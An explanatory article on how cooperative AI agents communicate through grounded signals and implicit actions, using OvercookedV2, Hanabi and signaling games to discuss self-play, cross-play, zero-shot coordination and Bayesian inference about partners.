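# Grounded and implicit communication between AI agents: signals, their costs, and what can be inferred from actions

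## What grounded and implicit communication are

AI agents communicate by passing information from an agent that has it to one that needs it. Some agents have a dedicated channel, such as text messages. Others can communicate only through their actions in a shared environment, and they can do this in two main ways. In grounded communication, an agent takes an action that makes the environment reveal a fact, such as pressing a button that lights up a display. Its partner can then rely on the display regardless of what it believes about the agent that pressed the button. In implicit communication, an agent works on the task, and its partner infers the fact from the actions it sees. Researchers study both mostly in small cooperative games, because the experimenter knows exactly what each agent could see.

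### A kitchen with one informed cook

One of these games is *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). It is a rebuilt version of Overcooked, a research game based on a popular video game about a restaurant kitchen. Two cooks move around a grid, fetching ingredients from dispensers. They put three into a pot, wait for the soup, tip it onto a plate and carry it to a delivery station. Both cooks receive every point, so neither gains by misleading the other.

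In the older research game, each cook could see the whole kitchen. In OvercookedV2, a cook sees only nearby cells (two in every direction in the 2025 experiments). The game picks a recipe at random and displays it where only one cook can see it. That cook is the *sender*, the agent that holds the hidden information, and the other is the *receiver*, the agent that needs it. The game draws a new recipe after each correct delivery, so the receiver's information goes out of date.

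A correct dish earns 20 points, and in layouts with a penalty a wrong one loses 20. Gessler and colleagues kept the penalty on in all their hidden-recipe experiments to discourage a cook with everything in reach from ignoring its partner and delivering the two soups in turn. With two equally likely recipes, a blind guess earns an average of ½ × 20 = 10 points without the penalty and ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0 with it.

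Some kitchens also have a button. A cook that presses it makes it display the current recipe for a set number of steps, and the team pays for the press. The designers left both the price and the duration adjustable. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, give the price as 5 points. CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a later reimplementation, charges the same and keeps the recipe lit for 10 steps of a 400-step episode. This is its map of the simplest kitchen with a button:

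```
CCBCCCCC
C  C=  O
R +Lu+ X
C  C=  T
CCBCCCCC
```

The plus signs mark where the cooks start, and C is a plain counter. The sender's room, on the left, has the recipe display (R), the button (L) set into the dividing wall, and two dispensers of broccoli (B), which neither recipe uses. The receiver's room, on the right, has onions (O), tomatoes (T), plates (=), the pot (u) and the delivery station (X). The receiver can see only two cells away, as far as the dividing wall, so the sender can communicate only by lighting the button or putting an object on one of the wall's counters.

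OvercookedV2 has three layout families for hidden recipes, each with a simple version and a larger one. The kitchen above belongs to the Grounded Coordination family, where the button is available.

The Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts have no button, but the game signals when a delivery succeeds. CoGrid's simple kitchen of this kind is the one above with a plain counter in place of the button. Suppose the sender puts broccoli on the wall, the receiver delivers tomato soup, and no success signal follows. Because there are only two recipes, the receiver can conclude that the right soup was onion, and that broccoli on the wall may mean onion from now on. If both cooks keep to that for the rest of the episode, they have a code formed during play, which is a convention that partners establish within one episode from the feedback they receive.

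Demo Cook layouts have neither the button nor the delivery signal. The pot stands between the two rooms, where both cooks can reach it and the receiver can watch what goes into it. The sender has the display and a supply of ingredients, while the plates and the delivery station are on the receiver's side, so the receiver must finish the dish the sender starts. In CoGrid's simple version, the sender could fill the pot alone, so interpreting the first onion correctly mostly saves time by letting the receiver fetch the second. CoGrid also drops the penalty for wrong dishes in these layouts, which Gessler and colleagues kept, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

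### Button, pot and counter

Pressing the button is a *grounded signal*, an action that makes the environment reveal a fact, so the receiver can rely on that fact whatever the sender's policy or intention. A sender that bumped into the button by accident would inform its partner just as well as one that pressed it on purpose. The sender controls whether and when the display lights up, but cannot make it show the wrong soup. To use the recipe, the receiver still has to be close enough to see the display while it is lit, remember the recipe after the light goes out, and have learned what the display is for.

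Dropping an ingredient into the pot is *implicit communication*, which means passing information through actions that also do the task. The receiver sees an onion go in and reasons that the sender can see the recipe, earns points only for the right soup, and so would be unlikely to add an onion to a tomato soup. These are all assumptions about the sender, and the rules guarantee none of them. If the sender added ingredients at random, the receiver would learn what is in the pot but nothing about the recipe. The cooks need no agreement in advance, though, because onions have to go into onion soup anyway.

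*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) counts the ingredients a partner is carrying as evidence, as well as those in the pot. An agent can see an onion in its partner's hand a few steps before the onion reaches the pot. In other settings, position alone can be enough. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes a chase in which two pursuers hunt one evader and choose their moves using only everyone's positions, so each pursuer learns from the other only by observing where it has gone.

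An *arbitrary signal* is an action with no meaning of its own, such as leaving an onion on a counter. It informs only those who share a *convention*, a rule that links an action to a meaning. A different rule would have worked just as well.

The onion on the counter doesn't belong in the same class as the button, even though the sender puts it there deliberately, spends time doing so, and leaves it in plain view. The game guarantees only that there is an onion on the counter. The onion might stand for "make onion soup" or "onions are finished, use the other one", or for nothing if the sender just needed its hands free. An onion does look more like onion soup than like tomato soup, and two cooks might both go by the resemblance, but each would be assuming that the other thinks the same way. In the kitchen on the map, they can't rely on this resemblance because the sender has only broccoli.

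*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two language models made conflicting guesses about what a signal meant. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, and the other sees the light and has to guess the animal. Gemini 3 Pro, as the first player, noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, and chose to use the light for a cat. GPT-5.2, as the second player, took the light to mean a dog and called this "the natural convention" in its written reasoning.

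The three differ in how they change the receiver's *belief*, meaning the probabilities it gives to what it cannot see. At first, the receiver gives onion and tomato a probability of one half each. A lit button makes it certain. An onion in the pot shifts its belief toward onion, by an amount that depends on how much it trusts the sender to know the recipe and to cook for points. Broccoli on the wall doesn't change its belief unless it thinks it shares a convention with the sender, in which case it can also become certain, possibly wrongly.

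*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that works in any game of this sort. The receiver interprets everything the partner has done so far as if the partner had acted at random. A random agent takes each action equally often whatever it privately knows, so its choices reveal nothing about that knowledge, and anything the receiver can still conclude is grounded. The lit recipe passes this test, and so does "there is an onion in the pot", but "the recipe is onion soup" fails if the pot is the only evidence for it. The same action can therefore convey both a literal fact that the environment guarantees and a further one that it does not.

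In linguistics, "grounding" instead means the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other, with nods, repetitions and questions. Both people must take part in this process, whereas a button in a kitchen shows the true recipe even if neither cook understands the other.

### What a hint contains in Hanabi

Much of the research on these questions uses the card game Hanabi, in which the literal content of a signal is easy to separate from what is inferred from it. Two to five people play as one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's hand but never their own. The team tries to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one,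 or use one of eight shared hint tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. If a player plays a card that is not the next in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. Discarding a card or successfully playing a 5 restores one hint token. The score is the number of cards successfully played, at most 25, or zero if the team loses all its lives.

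Suppose a player points out one card in a partner's hand and names it green. The partner now knows that this card is green and, since a hint must cover every green card in the hand, that the other four are not. The rules guarantee this, even if the player chose the hint at random. Now suppose the two have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable. The partner can then also conclude that the green card is playable, but this conclusion depends entirely on the agreement.

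Keen Hanabi players write such agreements down. One published set, the H-Group conventions, includes a worked example that Chirra and colleagues reproduce. The piles stand at red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and a player points out a single card as a 4. Literally, the card could be a 4 of any colour. Under the H-Group rule, the hint in this position is a request to play the card, so the card must be playable now. The yellow pile already has its 4 and the purple pile still needs a 3, so the card must be red, green or blue. Other rules in the set give the same kind of hint a different meaning. For example, a number hint on a 5 that its owner was about to discard is a request to keep the card.

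Conventions can also build on one another. Once both players expect each other to play any card that a hint marks as playable, holding such a card back can become a signal, perhaps that something more urgent needs doing. Hu and colleagues point out that people usually reason only a few levels deep in this way, and fewer with inexperienced partners.

### Training partners and strangers

Human Hanabi players can agree on conventions before the game, but artificial agents usually learn theirs with one another. Whether a signal works then depends on which agents learned together.

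An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Researchers write the policy as π(a | τ), the probability of taking action a after history τ. The history matters in the kitchen because the receiver must still act on a recipe after the display has gone dark. Both cooks receive the same reward, so the aim of training is to find a pair of policies that score well together. A setting with several agents, a partial view for each and one shared reward is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

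The usual training method is *self-play*, in which agents train with the same partners they will be tested with, typically copies of themselves. *Cross-play* means testing agents with partners from separate training runs.

Take two runs in the kitchen without a button. In run A the cooks come to use broccoli on the wall for onion soup and a bare wall for tomato. In run B they come to use the reverse. Neither code is better than the other. The points for each delivered dish follow from the rules of the game:

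| | Receiver from run A | Receiver from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender from run A** | +20 | −20 |
| **Sender from run B** | −20 | +20 |

Self-play scores are on the diagonal and cross-play scores are off it. If J(S, R) is the average score of sender S with receiver R, then the self-play score of run A is J(S_A, R_A) = 20. The cross-play score of the two runs is the average of both mixed pairings, ½ [J(S_A, R_B) + J(S_B, R_A)] = −20. With many runs, each landing on one code or the other by chance, about half of the mixed pairings would match and the average cross-play score would be near zero. Every run would still have a perfect self-play score of 20, so self-play alone is not enough to detect that agents trained together may fail with partners from other runs.

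Besides clashing codes, gaps in *state coverage* can lower a cross-play score. State coverage is how many of the situations a new partner may create the agent has already met in training. For example, a cook that has never seen a plate left on an odd counter may stall when a new partner leaves one there. More varied training could fix this without changing how the cooks communicate.

*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with an independently developed partner at the first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a problem for designers. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody can list in advance. The firms cannot coordinate on what each car will do, but they can agree on a general training method, and the problem is which method to choose.

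A small puzzle from the same work shows why the answer differs from ordinary training. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Swapping any of the nine is a *symmetry*, a relabelling of actions, objects or observations that leaves the game unchanged. Strangers who both aim for a 1-point lever therefore match one time in nine and average about 0.11, while strangers who both take the 0.9 lever get 0.9 every time. Agents in self-play can fix on one of the 1-point levers during training, so they have no reason to choose the 0.9 lever. The button in the kitchen is like the 0.9 lever because it scores slightly less than a free code would between partners who share one, but it shows the same thing to everybody.

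Researchers usually measure zero-shot coordination by cross-play, which pairs agents from runs of one method that differ only in their random starting point. Chirra and colleagues call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient. Agents that cannot work with partners from other runs of their own method have little chance with outsiders, but runs of one method may also share habits that outsiders lack. Chirra and colleagues also extend the problem to partners that agree on conventions, as Hanabi players do, without having trained together. They give each agent the H-Group rules in plain English and pair it with partners that follow the same rules.

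## Checking whether the agents need to communicate at all

Two cooks that score well with their training partners and badly with strangers may have a communication problem, or they may have had nothing to tell each other. Gessler and colleagues separate three causes of a drop in score from self-play to cross-play. The first is poor training, where a run stalls before it finds a good strategy and produces a weak cook that holds back every team it joins. The second is gaps in state coverage, which can make a cook freeze in unfamiliar situations. The third is clashing conventions, like the opposite broccoli codes of runs A and B. Longer training may fix the first problem and more varied training the second, but neither would let a cook know which broccoli code a stranger uses.

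Agents' conventions can clash even when no information is hidden. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a game called Dual Destination, in which two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and score when they stand on different green squares. Both see the whole grid, so neither knows anything about the world that the other doesn't. But one self-play pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and another on the reverse, so a mixed pair can end up heading for the same square.

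### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to show that agents can fail in cross-play even when their conventions don't clash. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N light bulbs comes on, and Bob has to name the animal from the bulb. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

The buttons are numbered from 0, and the pet counts as 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Pressing button *a* lights bulb 2*a* + pet, so button 3 lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. The bulb's number is always even for a cat and odd for a dog. Every button is therefore a grounded signal, and Alice can't mislead Bob about the pet whichever button she presses.

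So Bob can always be right, whoever Alice is. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents did well with their own partners and failed with partners from other pairs. Alice gains nothing by varying her button, so once she settles on button 3, Bob practises on bulbs 6 and 7 and hardly sees the rest. When he later meets an Alice who prefers button 0, his response to bulb 0 is a guess left over from early training. If those leftover guesses are arbitrary, he is right half the time and averages 0 points.

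The researchers then trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb during training, and he scored perfectly with all ten of the self-play Alices. This settles the cause, because a random sender has no code to learn, so Bob could only have gained practice from her. The same method can work as a test in other tasks, provided random behaviour doesn't disrupt them too much, as a cook moving at random mostly would.

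### What the original Overcooked tested

The older research version of Overcooked raises the same doubt on a larger scale. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with onion soup as the only dish and both players able to see everything, so neither had a recipe to pass on. Its self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with a model trained to imitate human players. Carroll and colleagues suggested that agents trained together may settle on opaque strategies. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) likewise found that self-play agents overfit to their partners. Strouse's remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and saved earlier versions of them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination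 that use Overcooked, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

Gessler and colleagues asked how much of the drop would disappear if agents just saw more situations. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more with varied starting states. Before each of ten rounds of training, they had the second group play in every pairing, including each agent with itself, and saved every tenth state from these games in a buffer. Each agent then trained in self-play, starting every episode from a state drawn at random from the buffer. Both groups had the same total amount of training, and no agent trained with a partner from another run.

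These are the average scores on the five standard layouts. A delivered soup is worth 20 points.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
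| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had no gap to explain. In Forced Coordination, varied starting states nearly closed it. In Counter Circuit they raised cross-play by 81 points, about four more soups per episode, but left a gap of 44. The researchers' claim that the method nearly closes the gap across all layouts is too strong for Counter Circuit and for Coordination Ring, where 71 points remain. Cross-play in Coordination Ring did reach 198, not far below the 214 that ordinary agents score with their own partners, but self-play rose as well because agents in some runs found a faster strategy worth around 300 points. Some of the remaining gap is therefore probably a training problem, since agents in other runs never found that strategy.

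The ten runs were also not fully independent. They all drew on one buffer, which their own mixed pairings had filled, and the cross-play test then paired the same ten agents. The experiment is good evidence about why ordinary agents fail, but weaker evidence that varied starts would prepare an agent for a partner from outside the group.

Other work supports this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) had already reported that more varied states in training improved Overcooked agents' results on a suite of hand-written test situations but lowered their average score in ordinary validation games. Jha and colleagues trained agents in self-play on a huge number of generated kitchens, with no variety of partners, and those agents cooperated better with strangers, including people.

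Coverage doesn't explain everything, however. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained in that way still disagreed about what to do in Counter Circuit. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot, some preferred to move left and others to go for the pot. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained on many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents with partners that took unusual routes because they had learned to avoid particular states. The agents scored 316 in cross-play and 333 in self-play in Coordination Ring, but the gap was larger in Counter Circuit, where they scored 168 and 246.

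Baseline scores also vary a lot between research groups. For ordinary self-play agents in Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues report a cross-play score of 10 and Gessler and colleagues report 138, although both report self-play scores of about 200. Because the gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends this much on the training set-up, it is a poor measure of how hard it is to coordinate in a layout.

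What does this do to the earlier claims? Self-play agents do play badly with people, and nothing in the state-augmentation experiment contradicts that, since it had no human partners. Gessler and colleagues themselves expect state coverage to be a harder problem with people, whose skills and strategies vary more. The part that weakens is the explanation. A low score with a stranger in the original game is not good evidence of an opaque code. A method such as Fictitious Co-Play may also have helped largely by putting its agents in more situations. And since neither cook ever knew anything the other needed, no score from those five layouts can show that an agent is able to pass on a hidden fact. (In the hidden-recipe kitchens of OvercookedV2, the same augmentation left most of the gap in place.)

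### What the message is worth

A more direct check, which doesn't involve strangers, is to train the team under two conditions and compare the scores. In the informed condition, the receiver always sees the current recipe without losing points. In the blind condition, neither cook sees it, because a receiver could otherwise work out the recipe from what the sender does. If the informed team scores no higher than the blind one, the agents don't need to communicate about the recipe, and pressing a button would only lose them points.

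The informed score is an upper bound because information the agents can ignore cannot lower the best score they can reach. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves more generally that values calculated as if the agents shared their observations, or saw the whole state, are upper bounds on what agents acting on separate observations can achieve.

The theorem is about the best possible policies, and trained agents can fall short of them. Gessler and colleagues first tried network designs from the older game, but the agents had trouble cooking the displayed recipe even when they could see everything, so the researchers had to redesign the network. Anyone who had run the informed condition with the older designs might have concluded that knowing the recipe was worth little.

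For a single order, the value of the message is the 20 points an informed cook earns minus the average score from guessing. With two equally likely recipes, guessing averages 0 points if wrong dishes are penalized and 10 if they aren't, so a signal can add at most 20 points per order, or 10 without the penalty.

More generally, let *r* be the reward for a correct dish, *c* the penalty for a wrong one and *p* the probability of the likelier recipe. A blind cook makes the likelier soup, or delivers nothing if that would lose points on average. The message is then worth

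V = r − max(0, p·r − (1 − p)·c).

If onion soup comes up nine times in ten, the blind cook averages 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points and V falls to 4. The receiver now gains little from learning the recipe, even though it is just as hidden as before.

Gessler and colleagues put the expected total over an episode at zero for a blind cook that delivers the two soups in turn. Under their rules, this cook actually earns more. The game draws a new recipe only after a correct delivery, so if onion soup was wrong, the order is still for tomato and the next soup is certain to be right. Half of all orders take one dish and earn 20 points. The other half take two dishes and earn −20 + 20 = 0. An order therefore averages 10 points and 1.5 dishes, or about 6.7 points per dish. Compared with this cook, the message is worth about 13.3 points per dish instead of 20. Loopholes like this are the reason to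 train a blind team as well as calculating its expected score.

### When hidden information matters

Information hidden from an agent can make no difference to how it should act. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed this in *SMACv2* for a popular benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent commands one army unit and sees only part of the battlefield. They trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number. On several maps, these agents won as often as agents with normal observations, and the approach failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. The battles began the same way every time, so a memorised sequence of moves was often enough.

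Likewise, if every kitchen episode required onion, tomato, onion and tomato in that order, cooks in self-play could memorise the list. The receiver, which never sees the display, would then need neither the button nor its partner's hints. In any game whose starting state and rules contain no randomness, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal.

Randomness alone doesn't make communication necessary. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that bears on another's present or future actions, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observations. If the game stocked the receiver's tomato dispenser only when the order was for tomato, the recipe would still be random and the display still out of sight, but the receiver could infer the recipe by looking at the dispenser. If neither cook could see the display, the recipe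 would still matter, but neither could tell the other what it was. OvercookedV2 meets the full condition because its recipe is random and the receiver's room contains no clue to it.

Researchers can also look for this in trained agents. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. One of their measures is the mutual information I(h_S ; a_R | h_R), where h_S and h_R are the histories of what the sender and receiver have seen and done, and a_R is the receiver's next action. It is above zero when the sender's history helps predict the receiver's action beyond what the receiver's own history allows. A scenario passed only if the measure exceeded the value they got after shuffling the agents' actions. One of the five original Overcooked layouts passed, compared with nine of eleven in OvercookedV2.

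The same audit found that memory did not reliably improve scores in any of the eleven newer layouts. This is surprising because the recipe display turns off after being lit, so remembering the recipe should help. Memory may not have helped because cooks trained in self-play often signal by leaving an ingredient on a counter, where it stays visible and no one has to remember it.

Unlike the informed and blind comparison, the audit describes the policies that two standard algorithms happened to learn. Its measures detect statistical dependence, which need not be causal, and they don't show how many points the information is worth. A layout that needs communication can also fail the audit if neither algorithm learned to communicate there.

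## Working out what an action can tell an observer

A receiver that needs the recipe may still be able to learn it without the button, by watching what its partner does. How much it can learn this way depends on what it assumes about its partner's policy, and without any assumptions it can learn nothing about the recipe.

### The same onion from three partners

Suppose that onion and tomato soup are equally likely, and the receiver sees its partner pick up an onion. Let *x* be the probability that the partner picks up an onion when the order is for onion soup, and *y* the probability that it does so when the order is for tomato. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the receiver's new belief in onion soup:

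P(onion soup | picks up an onion) = ½·x / (½·x + ½·y) = x / (x + y)

Everything on the right now depends on *x* and *y*, which describe the partner's policy. The rules of the game don't determine their values, so the receiver has to supply them.

| Assumed partner | x | y | Belief in onion soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks ingredients at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fetches the needed ingredient nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
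| Uses the reversed code, fetching the other ingredient nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An action is evidence about the recipe only if the partner would have been more likely to take it under one recipe than under the other. Unlike the first partner, a cook that always picks up an onion first, out of habit, doesn't act randomly, but it has *x* = *y* = 1, so the belief again stays at 0.5.

The reversed cook's actions reveal as much as the competent cook's, as long as the receiver knows about the reversal. If the receiver is wrong about the reversal, it does worse than it would by guessing. With the penalty for wrong dishes, a receiver that correctly trusts the competent cook averages 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points a dish. If it trusts the reversed cook in the same way, it averages −16, while guessing would average 0.

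The starting probabilities matter too. If nine in ten orders are for onion soup and the competent cook picks up a tomato, the belief in tomato soup rises only from 0.1 to 0.5, because a slip on a common order is then as likely as a correct move on a rare one. A second action adds evidence if the cook's slips are independent. With equally likely recipes, a second onion from the competent cook then raises the belief in onion soup from 0.9 to about 0.99. But if the cook's errors come from misreading the display, it will fetch the same wrong ingredient every time, so the second onion adds nothing.

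A receiver that isn't sure what sort of partner it has can average over the possibilities. If it assigns 80% probability to the competent cook, 15% to the random one and 5% to the reversed one, its belief after one onion is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.8.

### The grounded belief

A receiver can also decline to guess at its partner's reasons. Hu and colleagues define a *grounded belief* for this, which conditions on what the agent has observed and ignores why its partner acted. Write *w* for one possible complete course of the game so far, including everything hidden from the agent, and o₁, o₂, … for the agent's own observations. Then

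B(w) = P(w) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | w) / Σ P(w′) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | w′)

where the sum runs over every possible course w′. For the belief to leave the partner's reasons out, P(w) must cover only chance events, such as the draw of the recipe.

In the kitchen, the order is either onion or tomato, each with probability ½. The partner picks up an onion in both cases, so seeing this leaves the receiver's grounded belief in onion soup at 0.5. If the partner presses the button and the display reads "onion", the grounded belief rises to 1, because that observation has probability 1 under the onion order and 0 under the tomato order.

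An observer that assumes its partner is competent uses the same formula with one more factor for each course, the probability that a competent partner would have acted as this one did. For the onion, those factors are 0.9 and 0.1, which brings the belief back to 0.9.

An agent that uses the grounded belief never makes mistakes because of a wrong theory of its partner, but it ignores most of the available evidence when its partner is competent. Off-belief learning trains agents to act on this belief. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses a similar literal observer to measure how much Hanabi players rely on information beyond what the rules guarantee.

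### Two codes with nothing to choose between them

Even a clever receiver often can't work out its partner's code from the rules of the game. The philosopher David Lewis described a game that shows why in *Convention* (1969). Chance picks one of several states. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) retells one of Lewis's examples, in which a helper guides a truck driver by gestures.

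The kitchen with broccoli on the wall is a game of this kind. The sender has four possible rules: broccoli for onion soup only, broccoli for tomato soup only, always broccoli, or never. The receiver also has four rules: read broccoli as onion, read it as tomato, always make onion soup, or always make tomato soup. Of the sixteen combinations, two average 20 points per dish, two average −20, and the other twelve average 0.

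Swapping onion and tomato throughout the rules leaves the game unchanged but turns each of the two perfect codes into the other, so any argument from the rules for one code supports the other equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of convention require equally good alternatives of this sort. With *n* recipes and *n* signals there are *n*! perfect codes, so two strangers who each pick one at random will pick the same one half the time with two recipes, but only one time in 24 with four.

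A pair can also get stuck without a code. If the sender always puts out broccoli and the receiver always makes onion soup, neither can do better by changing alone, because the receiver learns nothing from the signal and the sender can't change the soup by varying it.

Picking up ingredients is different because the reversed code adds work. A cook that fetches a tomato to announce onion soup has to put it down again before it can start. The direct code therefore earns more points, which is a good reason for the receiver to give the reversed cook a low probability.

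### What can settle the meaning

When the rules allow more than one code, the two agents need something else in common. The surest way to get it is to train together or agree on a code in advance. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) gave their agents a separate network that estimates the partner's hidden information from its past actions. They trained this network on games played by the current policies. The agent doesn't have to guess *x* and *y*, because it has learned them from the policy it will be playing with. This stops working when the partner changes. Tian and colleagues point out that agents with separately trained belief networks succeed only as far as those networks resemble each other, and that starting weights and training data both affect the resemblance. They compare this with road safety education, which makes drivers' reasoning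 less varied.

Agents that haven't trained together can still rely on common knowledge of the goal, meaning that each knows what earns points, knows that the other knows it, and so on. When one agent puts an onion in the pot, this lets an unfamiliar partner infer which soup it is making. The same knowledge doesn't help the partner interpret broccoli, which is equally useless for both soups.

Salience can help people choose among options that the rules treat alike. *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) gives the example of two players who must each pick a basketball, a football or a squash ball and win if they match. If they both know that they play squash together, they will probably both pick the squash ball. Hu and colleagues rule this out in zero-shot coordination, where players can't use the labels of actions or objects to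 coordinate. An artificial agent that has only seen onions as a number in a grid has no reason to connect them with onion soup until it learns the recipe.

If nothing else shows which code the sender uses, the receiver can learn it from feedback. Suppose the receiver finds the two broccoli codes equally likely, and the sender follows its code nine times in ten. The first signal leaves the receiver's belief at 0.5, so it guesses a soup and learns from the delivery signal which recipe was right. If the recipe was onion soup, the code "broccoli means onion" now has a probability of 0.9. The next broccoli raises the belief in onion soup to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second matching round, a broccoli signal raises it to 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9 set by the sender's error rate.

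A correct dish doesn't prove that the two cooks understood each other. If the sender puts out the wrong signal and the receiver misreads it, the right soup can still come out. This is one reason the receiver shouldn't become certain of a code after a single success. According to *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games*, analyses of these games rarely discuss what should happen when two errors cancel out in this way.

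### Why an action can be hard to read

Even a receiver with a good idea of its partner's policy has to decide whether a particular action was a signal, part of the task or a mistake. If half the onions that end up on the wall counter are signals for onion soup and the other half are unrelated to the order, seeing a new one raises the receiver's belief in onion soup only from 0.5 to 0.75.

People can sometimes work out what an object is meant to communicate without having a convention for it. *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) found that participants in the US and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon, could infer the message somebody meant by placing an object. They could also remember the meaning for later encounters, so an inference can become a convention.

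Doing nothing is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues observe that an agent that expects its partner to be useful can conclude that a partner avoiding an apparently helpful action probably knows a reason not to take it. Suppose the sender can reach only onions. If the order is for onion soup, it starts filling the pot within ten steps nine times out of ten, and if the order is for tomato soup, it leaves the pot alone. After ten steps without an onion, the receiver's belief that the order is for onion soup falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. But trained cooks sometimes freeze in unfamiliar situations. If the receiver thinks there is an even chance that its partner is stuck and would stand still whatever the order, the same ten steps lower the belief only to about 0.35.

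The receiver may also miss the action. If it was at the delivery station when the onion went by, it has nothing to update on, and if it knows that it often misses things, it can infer very little from a minute in which it sees nothing happen. The sender has to work out whether its partner saw the action. In OvercookedV2, both cooks see equally far in every direction, so a sender that can see its partner knows that its partner can see it. When the partner is out of view, the sender has to choose between repeating the action and hoping that the partner saw it.

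### How far each side thinks about the other

Agents can infer more from a signal by considering what else their partner could have sent. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's Rational Speech Acts model (2012) formalises this for words that already have a literal meaning. For example, a speaker wants a listener to pick one of three cards, a green 1, a green 2 and a red 2, and may name either its colour or its number. The speaker says "green".

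A literal listener goes only by what the word means and gives each green card a probability of ½. The model then adds a speaker who chooses each word with probability proportional to the chance that it leads this listener to pick the right card. For the green 1, "one" works every time and "green" half the time, so the speaker says "green" with probability ½ / (½ + 1) = ⅓. For the green 2, "green" and "two" each work half the time, so the probability is ½. A listener who expects such a speaker applies Bayes' rule and gives the green 2 a probability of ½ / (½ + ⅓) = 0.6. "Green" still means the same thing, but this listener takes into account that a speaker who wanted the green 1 had a better word for it.

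If the speaker and listener reason through another round, the probability of the green 2 rises to about 0.64. Each round moves the probability in the same direction, so stopping early does little harm here. It becomes a problem when one more step of reasoning would reverse the meaning.

Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, built a game in which the same token can mean opposite things. Two players face three boxes, each holding a banana or a scorpion, and try to collect as many bananas as possible. Only the sender can see inside. The sender can put tokens on boxes, and the receiver then chooses which to open, using one axe per box. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas there are, but on half of the trials a wall hides them from the receiver. When both players could see the shadows, senders with two bananas and two tokens marked the bananas on 98% of trials.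 With two bananas, two axes and only one token, they marked the scorpion 91% of the time, so the receiver had to read the token as a warning and open the other two boxes.

The 22 students in this experiment changed partners on every trial, so no pair had time to build up a code, but the reversed signal was still the most common choice for both senders and receivers from the first trial that called for it. Its use also depended on what the two players knew they had in common. When the wall hid the shadows, senders marked the scorpion on only 48% of trials. When the shadows were visible but the receiver had just one axe, so that marking a single banana was enough, they marked the scorpion on 32%.

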